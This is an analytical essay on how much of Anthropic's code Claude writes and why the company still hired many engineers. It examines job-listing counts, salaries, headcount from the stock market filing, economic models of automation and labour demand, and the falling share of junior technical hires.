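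AI can write 90% of the code without doing 90% of the work. In the same month, Campbell (2026) reported that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. "Leads" is vaguer than "writes", but it is more relevant to how much of an engineer's job AI has taken over.

Outsiders have only partly been able to check how much faster all this makes the company. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

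The table sets each way of counting against the deadline for the 90% forecast.

| Code counted | Around the deadline, September 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, all of Anthropic | About 50%, by Redwood Research's estimate in October | Over 80% in May 2026; over 90% in September 2026 if "contributions" means lines |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50%, by the same estimate | 90% or more, by the leaders' estimate in the June 2026 paper |
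| Merged lines on the teams that used AI most | About 90% | About 90% for Claude Code's own code in January 2026, though the spokesperson did not mention lines |
| The whole software industry | Far below 90% | About 29% of American Python functions on GitHub, in a study from January 2026 |

If the filing does refer to lines, Claude's measured share of merged code passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six months. Redwood Research's estimate of 9 to 15 months was probably a little short too. Amodei also suggested, more tentatively, that AI might be writing essentially all the code by March 2026. That was wrong by this measure as well, because two months after that date Anthropic could say only that the share was above 80%.

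## What can hundreds of job listings tell us about hiring?

Anthropic kept advertising for engineers while Claude wrote a growing share of its code. The listings show that the company wanted more people, but they are a poor guide to how many it hired. Its stock market filing is a better guide, and shows that the staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026.

### What an open role is evidence of

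Denain and Hutcheson analyzed the listings on several leading AI companies' careers pages for Epoch AI. They warned that listings show the jobs a company is trying to fill, but little about its present staff. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. Outsiders also can't tell whether a single listing, such as one for a research engineer, will lead to one hire, ten or none.

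The number of openings also depends on how long each one stays up. A company that posts 100 jobs a month and takes a month to fill each one has about 100 openings at a time. If each job takes three months to fill, it has about 300, although it is hiring the same number of people. A rising count can mean that a company is hiring more or that it is struggling to find the people it wants.

Some of Anthropic's listings stay up for a long time. The company first published *Staff Software Engineer, Claude Code* (2026) on 7 August and was still updating it on 30 November. In those almost four months, it may have hired nobody through the listing, or hired a dozen people and left it up to find more.

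The 188% increase was in advertised jobs, not employees. AI Productivity wrote that Anthropic "kept adding headcount" in the job its leaders said was ending, and that it apparently needed 188% more engineers than before. If a company with 500 engineers goes from 20 openings to 58, its openings increase by 190%, but hiring one person for each opening would increase its engineers by about 12%.

### What Anthropic was advertising for

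Denain and Hutcheson collected their data in early March 2026, about six weeks before India Today published its count. The largest group of openings at Anthropic was in go-to-market roles, which involve selling a product or helping customers adopt it. OpenAI's openings had also shifted toward these roles over the year.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
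|---|---|---|---|---|
| All go-to-market roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Go-to-market roles helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

A month before the press described Anthropic as eager to hire engineers, its careers page listed more jobs in selling and installing its products than in any other category.

The two descriptions overlap because the adoption jobs, such as solutions architect and forward deployed engineer, are technical. Growth in these jobs may mean that customers find AI hard to put to use, as Denain and Hutcheson suggested. But a company with many more customers would need more of these people even if each customer found AI no harder to put to use than before.

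The share of Anthropic's openings outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69%, but the number of those openings could still have grown. For example, if total openings doubled from 250 to 500 in that time, those outside go-to-market would have risen from about 208 to 345.

Listings are probably most useful for showing what a company plans to build. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was looking for people to oversee outside firms that design and build data centers. Five of Anthropic's product and engineering openings were specifically for improving Claude Code, while OpenAI had ten for its rival tool, Codex. Five is surprisingly few for such an important product, but the count may be misleading because engineers who work on shared infrastructure often serve several products.

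OpenAI's 21 chip jobs were 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 openings. Having several hundred openings was therefore not unusual for a large AI company in the spring of 2026.

### Where could 429 have come from?

India Today's figure of about 429 engineering roles is hard to reconcile with the other counts. The most detailed of these is in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), which Fortune published in late August. It reported more than 500 open roles, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security.

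| Month in 2026 | Counted by | Jobs included | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | ITPro | Product engineering and design, and software engineering for infrastructure | 50 |
| April | India Today | "Engineering roles" | About 429 |
| May | Zero G Talent | All departments | 404 |
| August | Fore | All departments | More than 500 |

Fortune's "AI research and engineering" category probably leaves out most ordinary software engineering, so comparing its 60 jobs with the 429 doesn't show that India Today was wrong by a factor of seven. The category appears to be a single department, and many of Anthropic's engineers work in others. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Claude Code* listing, for example, comes under product engineering and design. The 60 jobs were also about 12% of the August list, the same share that Epoch AI had classed as research in March.

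The August total is a better test. If about 90 of some 500 openings were in sales, roughly 410 were left for all other departments, including law and finance, so the list could hardly have included 429 engineering jobs.

Epoch AI's percentages allow a similar check closer to April. Go-to-market roles made up 31% of openings, so Anthropic would have needed at least 620 openings to have 429 engineering jobs, even if every other role, including legal and accounting, counted as engineering. Counting the technical adoption jobs as engineering too would lower the minimum to about 540. Anthropic might have had that many openings in April, but Zero G Talent found only 404 a month later.

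Garg may have added up several departments. ITPro's two categories in February and Fortune's figures for research and security in August total about 160 openings, a little over a third of Garg's 429. That total mixes two dates and probably misses some teams, so the real number of engineering jobs in April could have been much higher, but it would have to be more than twice that total to match Garg's figure.

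A keyword search could have produced a larger number. The Claude Code listing opens with a paragraph about the company that mentions engineers, policy experts and business leaders. If Anthropic puts the same paragraph in all its listings, a full-text search for "engineer" would also return jobs for lawyers and salespeople. This would explain why 429 is so close to Zero G Talent's total for the whole company.

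Counting openings city by city could also have inflated the total. The staff engineer listing from August covers San Francisco, New York and Seattle, so it would be counted three times.

The figure of 429 could reflect a broad definition of engineering, a search that returned almost every listing, or a list that was briefly much longer than it was in May. Only a copy of the careers page from mid-April could show which. In each case Anthropic was advertising for a lot of engineers, but the other counts make it doubtful that all 429 openings were for people who build software.

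### What the salaries mean

Fore gives a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, the same range India Today quoted. "Staff" here is a grade, usually the one above senior. Much of the April coverage therefore quoted the pay of highly experienced engineers alongside a count of engineering jobs at every level.

The Claude Code listing may have a higher ceiling, $560,000, because its title did not specify a grade, so the range had to cover several. Incentive pay, shares and benefits might come on top of this.

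Advertised salaries can also differ from what people are paid. American employers have to state a salary when they sponsor a foreign worker for an H-1B visa, and dev.ua's *Over $1 million base salary* reproduces figures that Business Insider collected from Anthropic's applications. Base pay for technical staff in 2026 ran from $133,952 to $1.38 million. The top of that range is unusual. The article singles out two salaries above $1 million, and the records don't describe either person's job. The lowest salary is less than half of what Anthropic advertised for a staff engineer. These records cover only people who needed a visa, but they show that a single range is a poor guide to pay at the company.

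Anthropic also pays well for jobs outside engineering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Lists Executive Communications Writer Role With Salary Up to $345,000* (2026) describes an October listing for someone to write for the company's leaders, with a salary of at least $295,000. Applicants needed eight years of experience in similar work. Claude can write both prose and code, so a critic could have built the same story around this listing. The listing also weakens the argument that a $400,000 engineering salary shows that engineers are especially hard to replace. Anthropic seems to pay experienced people a lot in general, and it competes for engineers with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

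For many employees, salary is the smaller part of their pay. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reported an average compensation cost of $106,920 per month across all employees. That is about $1.28 million a year, more than three times the top of the staff engineer's range. The average appears to come from dividing the third-quarter bill by the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. Anthropic had fewer employees earlier in the quarter, so the true average was probably a little higher.

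Most of the recent growth in this cost came from share-based pay. It rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while cash pay rose by $510 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic attributed both increases to having more staff.

The cost of shares in a company's accounts can be very different from their eventual value to employees. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put employees' holdings at a reported $232 billion after the company joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November. The average of about $44 million each is a bad guide to what a typical employee has, because people who joined early received their shares when the company was worth far less and have gained much more than someone who arrived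 in September.

### How fast the staff grew

The headcount figures come from Anthropic's stock market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October. An earlier figure comes from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated newsletter item evidently written in 2023. The table's figure for autumn 2025 is an estimate based on Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which reported that the company had tripled in size in a year.

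| Date | Employees | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes, from the filing |
| Autumn 2025 | About 1,800 | Estimate: a third of the 2026 figure |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the filing |

Fore wrote in Fortune in August that Anthropic had "more than 2,500 employees", about half the number the filing lists for five weeks later. Fore's figure was probably out of date. If the company grew at a steady rate between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, it would have passed 2,500 employees in about January or February 2026.

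An outside estimate supports the filing's account of very rapid growth. In November, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, about half the staff had joined since February.

Anthropic was growing at a similar rate before Claude Code existed. Its staff more than tripled during 2023 and roughly tripled again by the end of 2024. It tripled once more in the year to September 2026, when Claude was writing most of the company's merged code. The company added far more people in that latest period, about 3,500 compared with about 215 in the 2023 period. These totals show no sign that automating code slowed the company's overall growth, but they can't show how many people Anthropic would have hired without Claude.

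In GrepJob's chart, kylem866 found that openings for software engineers rose 170% between January 2025 and late February 2026, to 2.7 times their earlier number. If Anthropic's headcount grew steadily, it nearly tripled in about the same period, so these openings roughly kept pace with the company. This is good evidence that Anthropic still wanted to hire engineers, but it does not show that engineers had become a higher priority than other staff. Epoch AI's data for a similar period suggest that the priority was shifting toward sales.

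A percentage without a starting number is also hard to compare with the other counts. The chart's 170% increase could mean growth from 20 openings to 54, close to ITPro's total for February, or from 160 to 432, close to India Today's total for April.

### More hires than listings

Anthropic's headcount rose by an average of about 290 people a month in the year to September 2026. It must have hired more than that, because some people left. Its careers page showed about 400 openings across all departments in May and more than 500 in August. At that average rate, headcount would grow by the number of listed openings in less than two months.

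Anthropic must therefore have been replacing its listings very quickly, hiring several people through many of them, or hiring a lot of people without advertising. The staff engineer listing that stayed up from August to the end of November suggests that some listings led to multiple hires. If the number of openings held steady at 500 and each listing stayed up for four months, about 125 would close every month. In that case, 290 new employees would mean more than two hires per closed listing. One listing doesn't show how long they usually last, but the result fits Epoch AI's warning that a single listing can lead to many hires.

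The April stories may therefore have exaggerated the number of engineering vacancies while making Anthropic's overall hiring look smaller than it was. By the end of September, the company had added several times the 429 people a reader might have expected, in all kinds of jobs.

Sales grew even faster than the staff. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports annual revenue of more than $6.6 million for each employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. This rise doesn't measure how much AI helps each employee, because Anthropic sells access to models that run on huge numbers of computers, and it can sell much more of that access without hiring in proportion. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel.

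The total headcount does not separate engineers from salespeople, so it cannot show how many of the roughly 3,500 additional employees build software. Wallstreetcn's summary reports that the number of technical jobs was still rising, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions had become a smaller share of technical hiring.

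## Why would a company hire more engineers when AI writes its code?

The number of engineers a company needs depends on how much software it wants and how many hours of human work each piece takes. AI reduces the hours, which on its own would mean fewer engineers. But the company may also want more software, because software has become cheaper to make or because the business is growing for some other reason. If the amount of software grows faster than the hours per piece shrink, the company has to hire more engineers.

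*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes the same opposing forces inside a firm. It adds that AI changes how a firm divides tasks among its jobs, so the firm may want more of one kind of engineer and fewer of another.

### If coding took no time at all

Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week coding, and AI takes over all of it at no cost. Deciding what to build, reviewing and testing still take the other 60%. The engineer can now finish in three days what used to take five, and so produces 1.67 times as much in a full week. In general, if coding takes a share t of an engineer's time and becomes free, output per engineer rises to 1/(1 − t) times its old level. (Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster.)

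The tasks that AI does not yet do well are bottlenecks. If these tasks take an engineer three days and coding already takes no time, a faster coding model cannot raise the engineer's output further.

A 2019 paper cited in the essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* found that estimates of the share of time developers spend coding ranged from 9% to 61% across earlier studies. If coding took no time, output would rise by a factor of 1.1 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end.

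Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on engineers being able to spend the time they save on the rest of the job. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation spreads through an economy, similarly assumes by default that people move seamlessly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. An engineer who is excellent at coding but bad at talking to customers might not manage that.

AI-written code also creates work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the time to write a specification for a medium-sized feature at 45 to 90 minutes, and the time for a senior developer to check one AI suggestion at 4.3 minutes. If specifying and checking took 4 of the 16 hours that AI saved in a 40-hour week, an engineer's output would rise by a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.67.

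The best evidence for bottlenecks comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It uses data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits. They published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions of a program that people can install. By the formula above, releases would rise that much if coding had taken up 23% of the job's time and now took none. One release can contain much more than another, so the comparison is rough.

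Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra AI output can replace human effort at the next stage. At zero, extra output cannot replace any human effort, as in the example of the three-day bottleneck. They estimated the elasticity at 0.25, which is low enough that even unlimited code would produce only a limited amount of additional software.

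AI can also make a bottleneck worse. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked coding and project records at 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the study found no detectable increase in finished work and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

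### Why the remaining work becomes more valuable

Bottlenecks can also help explain why a company might pay engineers more after automating part of their job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from the idea that one bad step can ruin a whole product. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a product's value is found by multiplying together the quality of each task, and when AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest.

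Suppose a job has five equal tasks, and AI takes over two of them and does them as well as the engineer did. The engineer now has 1.67 times as long for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, and the value of the output is the product of the tasks' quality, that value rises to about 4.6 times its previous level (1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67). The output would still improve if AI did its two tasks slightly less than half as well as the engineer. This calculation overstates the gain, since spending twice as long on a code review rarely makes it twice as good, but the effect is plausible. It is one possible reason for a company to offer engineers $400,000 when AI can write their code.

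Companies don't necessarily hire more engineers when each engineer becomes more valuable. The economist Alex Imas illustrates this with a calculator factory in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the factory fires nine workers. If the lower price makes customers want far more than a hundred a day, it hires more workers.

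### How much more software people want

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. Let h be the fraction of the original human hours that each unit of software still takes. If coding took 40% of those hours and now takes none, h is 0.6.

Suppose that the price of software falls in proportion to the hours needed to write it, to h times its old level, and that the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price. People then want h^(−e) times as much software. Each unit takes h times as many hours as before, so total hours change by a factor of h × h^(−e), or h^(1−e).

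With h = 0.6 and e = 1.5, people want 2.15 times as much software, and total engineering hours rise by a factor of 1.29. With e = 0.5, they want only 1.29 times as much, and hours fall to 0.77 of what they were. At e = 1, hours stay the same. If nothing else changes, automating coding therefore creates work for engineers when e is above 1 and removes it when e is below 1.

The price probably falls less than this in practice, because a company may keep some of the savings as profit and has to pay for the AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts the cost of heavy agent use at $500 to $2,000 per developer per month. That is at most 6% of the monthly pay of an engineer with a base salary of $405,000 a year, but the AI cost matters more as the human share of the total cost shrinks.

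Nobody has a good estimate of e for software as a whole. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* argues that it is high. Machines eliminated most farm jobs because people can eat only so many calories, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold and the number of American programmers has risen from almost none in 1950 to millions. In a ten-year forecast, *We are all Product Engineers now*, the developer Seldo (2026) goes further and assumes that there is no upper limit to how much software people need. For example, dentists, schools and government departments have bad websites because they cannot afford better ones at current prices. Seldo admits that unlimited demand is a very big assumption, and that anyone who rejects it probably thinks the profession is doomed.

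The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Since 1950 computers have become enormously cheaper and have spread to offices, phones and cars, so people would have wanted far more software even if the cost of writing it had never changed. The essay also cites Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than it would have without AI. If demand were very elastic and had already responded, AI should have made employment grow faster. (Their method misses self-employed people, as the essay points out.)

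A study of four app marketplaces gives more direct reasons for doubt. Demirer and colleagues found a broad rise in the number of new apps since mid-2025, with a sharp acceleration in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of the apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large gap because most software engineers work outside the software industry.

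Fortune (2026) raised a similar doubt about professional services in April, arguing that cheaper legal memos and financial models create work only if customers already wanted many more of them. Cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

AI can also affect hiring at one company differently from hiring across its industry. A company that uses AI to cut its prices and takes customers from a rival may need more engineers while the rival needs fewer. Raymond and Dillon warn that the firm-level results in their own study can miss jobs lost at competitors. The same limitation applies to using Anthropic's vacancies as evidence about software engineers in general.

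### Growth that has nothing to do with price

A company can also need more software because it has more customers, more products or stronger competitors. If it needs three times as much software and each unit takes 60% as many hours, it needs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times as much labor. This is true even if e is zero, meaning that cheaper software alone would not make the company want more of it.

Growth of this kind is probably the main reason for Anthropic's hiring. Its revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year, as its staff roughly tripled and its revenue per employee rose almost fivefold. Its need for software could have grown much more slowly than that and still required more engineers. Even if AI had made its engineers four times as productive, which was the median estimate in Anthropic's own staff poll in March 2026, the company would have needed more of them if the amount of software it needed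 grew more than fourfold.

Some of this growth is connected to automation, though. Anthropic sells the tool that writes the code, so an improvement in Claude both reduces the hours its engineers spend on each feature and brings in customers who want more features. Most employers get only the time savings.

Established companies show what can happen without such growth. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 large firms that used GitHub, comparing those whose contracts came up for review early with those reviewed later. GitHub had set the review schedules before it had Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and a review made a firm more likely to buy Copilot. Among firms that bought it because of an early review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. They found no change in departures or in the total number of technical staff over the first year.

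In those firms, the savings in labor seem to have outweighed any extra demand for software. Hiring can fall a lot before headcount visibly changes, since each quarter's recruits are a small fraction of the staff. The data end in June 2025 and cover an assistant that mostly suggested code and answered questions, so they are not enough to determine the effect of agents. Chen and Stratton's data on agents run to March 2026 and show no clear effect on the number of engineers, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

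### Amodei's "just as many software engineers"

Amodei made his own version of the argument at Dreamforce in October 2025, where he also defended his 90% forecast. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company*, a digest of a Business Insider report, quotes him as saying that when Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and possibly more. He said they can edit the code, write the hardest 10% themselves or supervise a group of AI models, and end up "10 times more productive". The Daily Star reported that he called this a "rebalancing".

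Handing over 90% of their coding to AI would not make engineers ten times as productive. An engineer who codes two days a week would save 36% of their time, which leaves h at 0.64 and raises output by a factor of 1.56. Even if coding took up 61% of the job, the highest figure in the 2019 paper, output would rise by a factor of only 2.2. To become ten times as productive, engineers would have to hand over 90% of all their work, including meetings, testing and decisions about what to build.

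Amodei's claim about the number of engineers is easier to defend. A company whose engineers become 1.56 times as productive still needs the same number if it wants 1.56 times as much software, and a fast-growing company could easily want that. But if they become ten times as productive, the company has to want ten times as much software to need them all. Amodei said the result was what "usually" happens, but he didn't say where the extra demand would come from.

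By May 2026 Amodei was making the same argument about 90% of the whole job, with the remaining 10% expanding to fill people's time. An engineer who spends the whole week on what used to take half a day can do it for ten times as many projects. Whether all the engineers keep their jobs depends on whether there are that many projects to do. The table shows the total hours of engineering work, relative to before automation, when AI takes over 40% or 90% of the work.

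| Demand for software | 40% automated (h = 0.6) | 90% automated (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not respond to price (e = 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Responds weakly (e = 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Responds in proportion (e = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Responds strongly (e = 1.5) | 1.29 | 3.16 |
| Triples for other reasons (e = 0) | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Growth in software needed to keep total hours the same | 1.67 times | 10 times |

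If demand for software triples, there is more than enough work for all the current engineers when AI does 40% of it, but only enough for three in ten when AI does 90%. If demand is very sensitive to price, the number of jobs would still grow at 90%, but only because people would want about 32 times as much software as before.

Amodei mentioned the Jevons paradox in the same talk, which gives the reason missing in October. Lichtenberg objected that this kind of adjustment takes time, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind. Customers may need years to think of ten times as many uses for software, while a company can stop hiring within a month.

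### Textiles, steel and cars

Demand can also be elastic for a long time and then become less so. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) examined two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing employment grew along with productivity for a century or more before further productivity gains began to reduce it. Bessen attributes this to demand that was highly elastic at first and eventually became satiated. A family with one change of clothes buys a lot more when cloth gets cheaper, until their wardrobes are full.

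The formula shows how this could happen in software. Suppose one wave of automation cuts the hours per unit by 40% while e is 1.5. Total hours of work rise to 1.29 times their original level. A second wave cuts the hours per unit by another 40%, but by then people have most of the software they want and e has fallen to 0.5, so total hours return to their original level. A third wave like the second reduces them to 0.77 times that level.

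During the first wave, engineers would see automation and hiring rise together and might reasonably conclude that automation increases hiring. That would be true of the first wave but not of the next two. The industries Bessen studied took generations to reach the point where automation stopped increasing hiring. Software may be far from that point, but a hiring boom in 2026 cannot show how far.

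### When the last bottleneck goes

All of these arguments for more hiring require h to be above zero. If AI does the whole job, h is zero, and a company needs no human labor to make software, however much demand grows.

This is easy to miss in the formula h^(1−e), because when e is above 1, the amount of work for people keeps growing as h shrinks. In the formula, the price falls toward zero along with h, so demand grows without limit. But AI costs money to run, so the actual price cannot fall that far. Suppose the running costs are 5% of what the software used to cost, and e is still 1.5.

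| Human hours left per unit | Software demanded | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no AI) | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 17 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 68 | 0.68 |
| None | 89 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, engineers have the most work when AI does 90% of the job. Further automation then reduces their work, even though demand for software keeps growing. A company at the 90% point would employ more engineers than ever, and its careers page would look the same whether the remaining 10% would disappear next year or last for decades.

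The final stage could also come abruptly. Imas compares two jobs in which automating one more task costs $10 million. In the first, 19 other tasks remain, so the company still has to employ somebody to do them. In the second, it is the last task, so automating it saves the entire salary and the company has a much stronger reason to pay. One reader of the essay concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

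*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect sudden changes. In its model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final result. Adding a step to the chain saves a human check but makes an error more likely. If AI gets each of four steps right 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time, and the company will probably keep the intermediate checks. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds 96% of the time, and the company might remove all those checks at once. Small improvements in AI can therefore change little for a while and then eliminate several tasks together. As the model predicts, data on how people use AI show that it is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighboring ones.

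People disagree about whether AI will ever leave software engineers with no work. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's head of economics wrote in July 2026 that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any job in the US Labor Department's occupational database. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that deciding what to build and being accountable for the result will resist automation however capable AI becomes. Seldo expects agents to take over reviewing, testing and running software as well, leaving people to work out what customers want. Amodei expects AI to do the engineer's present job end to end, and in his January essay he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". Such a substitute would also make it harder for engineers to find new tasks to move into.

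Accountability is the strongest reason to think some human work will remain, since a society can insist on it regardless of what AI can do. But that doesn't mean many engineers will remain. One person could be legally responsible for software that once took a team of fifty, and if checking it properly took a few hours a month, h would be very close to zero.

Full automation could still take a long time. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model when an economy becomes fully automated and when it stops partway. Where it does become fully automated, they find that the share of tasks people do shrinks ever more slowly, following a power law. Under the simplest power law, a share that had fallen to 10% after ten years would still be 1% after a hundred. Their model describes a whole economy, so a single occupation such as software engineering could be fully automated much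 sooner.

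## Whom does Anthropic hire now, and how has its engineers' work changed?

Anthropic now hires mostly experienced engineers, and a growing part of their work is managing agents. The share of juniors among its technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's workforce that Wilmers and colleagues published on 16 October 2026.

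### A company studying itself

Wilmers and colleagues used data that outside researchers rarely see: employment records, logs of how staff use AI, surveys, calendars, messaging patterns on Slack, and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. They also counted the output of particular jobs, such as code commits and signed contracts, and interviewed 17 employees to help interpret the numbers.

But nobody else can check the results, because Anthropic published charts and totals without the underlying records, as a Korean summary on the developers' forum PyTorchKR points out. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study takes the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Anthropic Says AI Agents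 Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

The timing supports Posada's suspicion, since Anthropic filed to go public ten days after the study came out, and investors may like a company that gets more work out of fewer people. But the study also includes findings that are awkward for Anthropic, such as the fall in junior hiring. Wilmers and colleagues wrote that the company had tripled in size in a year, which roughly agrees with the headcounts in the stock market filing, which imply growth of about 2.7 times a year. There is no similar check on the figures for juniors or for agents' working hours.

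### Fewer juniors, but in a growing company

The study compares technical departments, such as engineering and research, with the rest of the company from March 2025 to June 2026.

| Share who were junior | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Non-technical hires | Little different | 26% |
| Non-technical staff | Little different | 25% |

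The share of technical job listings for junior roles also fell, to 6%, with a particularly steep drop after December 2025. So most of the engineering jobs that reporters counted in April were probably for experienced engineers.

According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster. As a result, technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the staff.

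Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 610 technical staff, 128 of whom are junior. It then triples to 3,000 employees. At the new proportions, it has 1,680 technical staff, 235 of whom are junior. The number of junior technical staff has risen by more than 80%, while the number of more senior technical staff has tripled. Bot Mutiny wrote that junior "headcount dropped from about 21% to 14%", which readers could easily take to mean that Anthropic had cut junior staff.

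The number of juniors hired each month may have barely changed. Their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, so their number fell only if technical hiring less than tripled. If Anthropic grew at the steady rate its filing implies, it was adding over three times as many people a month in June 2026 as in March 2025, although a smaller proportion of them were technical. A junior applicant was still less likely to be hired if the number of applicants grew along with the company.

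### How much of the decline is due to AI?

According to Wilmers and colleagues, the idea that Anthropic needed fewer juniors first came up in its core technical departments in January 2026. It came from the teams that used Claude most, which could increasingly leave coding and finding bugs to it. Newer models strengthened the impression. One employee said Claude helped performance engineers so much that it had changed what the company was looking for "basically overnight". Also in January, Amodei said at Davos that he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior people.

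By April, engineering and research teams were giving less priority to hiring for lower-level technical roles. Wilmers and colleagues surveyed managers that month, when India Today and others were reporting that Anthropic had hundreds of vacancies. Most said they were hiring for different skills because of AI. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire less.

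These answers are the closest thing to evidence of how many people Anthropic would have hired without Claude, but they don't include how many fewer people each manager hired. A manager who wanted eight new engineers but hired six because of AI would have hired less while still expanding the team. Most managers in both groups did not report hiring less.

Anthropic had other reasons to prefer experienced people. It had become rich and famous, so it could attract engineers who might have turned it down two years earlier. That would probably have reduced the share of juniors in sales and finance too, yet about a quarter of non-technical hires were still junior in mid-2026. In the study, the number of juniors also grew more slowly in jobs where employees used Claude for more complex work, according to a chart reproduced by Wallstreetcn. Together with the managers' answers, this makes AI a likely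 cause of much of the decline. It is harder to explain any fall between March 2025, when the figures begin, and January 2026, when teams started to discuss the idea.

Wallstreetcn wrote that non-technical departments showed a similar trend, which seems to conflict with the steady share of juniors there. But its examples concern how few administrative staff Anthropic has added as it has grown, and a department can stay small without changing its mix of junior and senior people. Agents and outside contractors do some of the work that would normally require more staff. One administrative assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said that the team had moved on to higher-level planning.

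### Why experience is worth more

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work.

For example, suppose one in five of a senior researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of a junior's. If each can test ten ideas a year, the senior has two successes a year and the junior has one every two years. If Claude lets each test 100, the senior has 20 successes a year and the junior has five. Both are ten times as productive, but the gap between them has grown from 1.5 successes a year to 15. A company with limited positions, or limited computers for experiments, has more reason than before to give them to the senior researcher.

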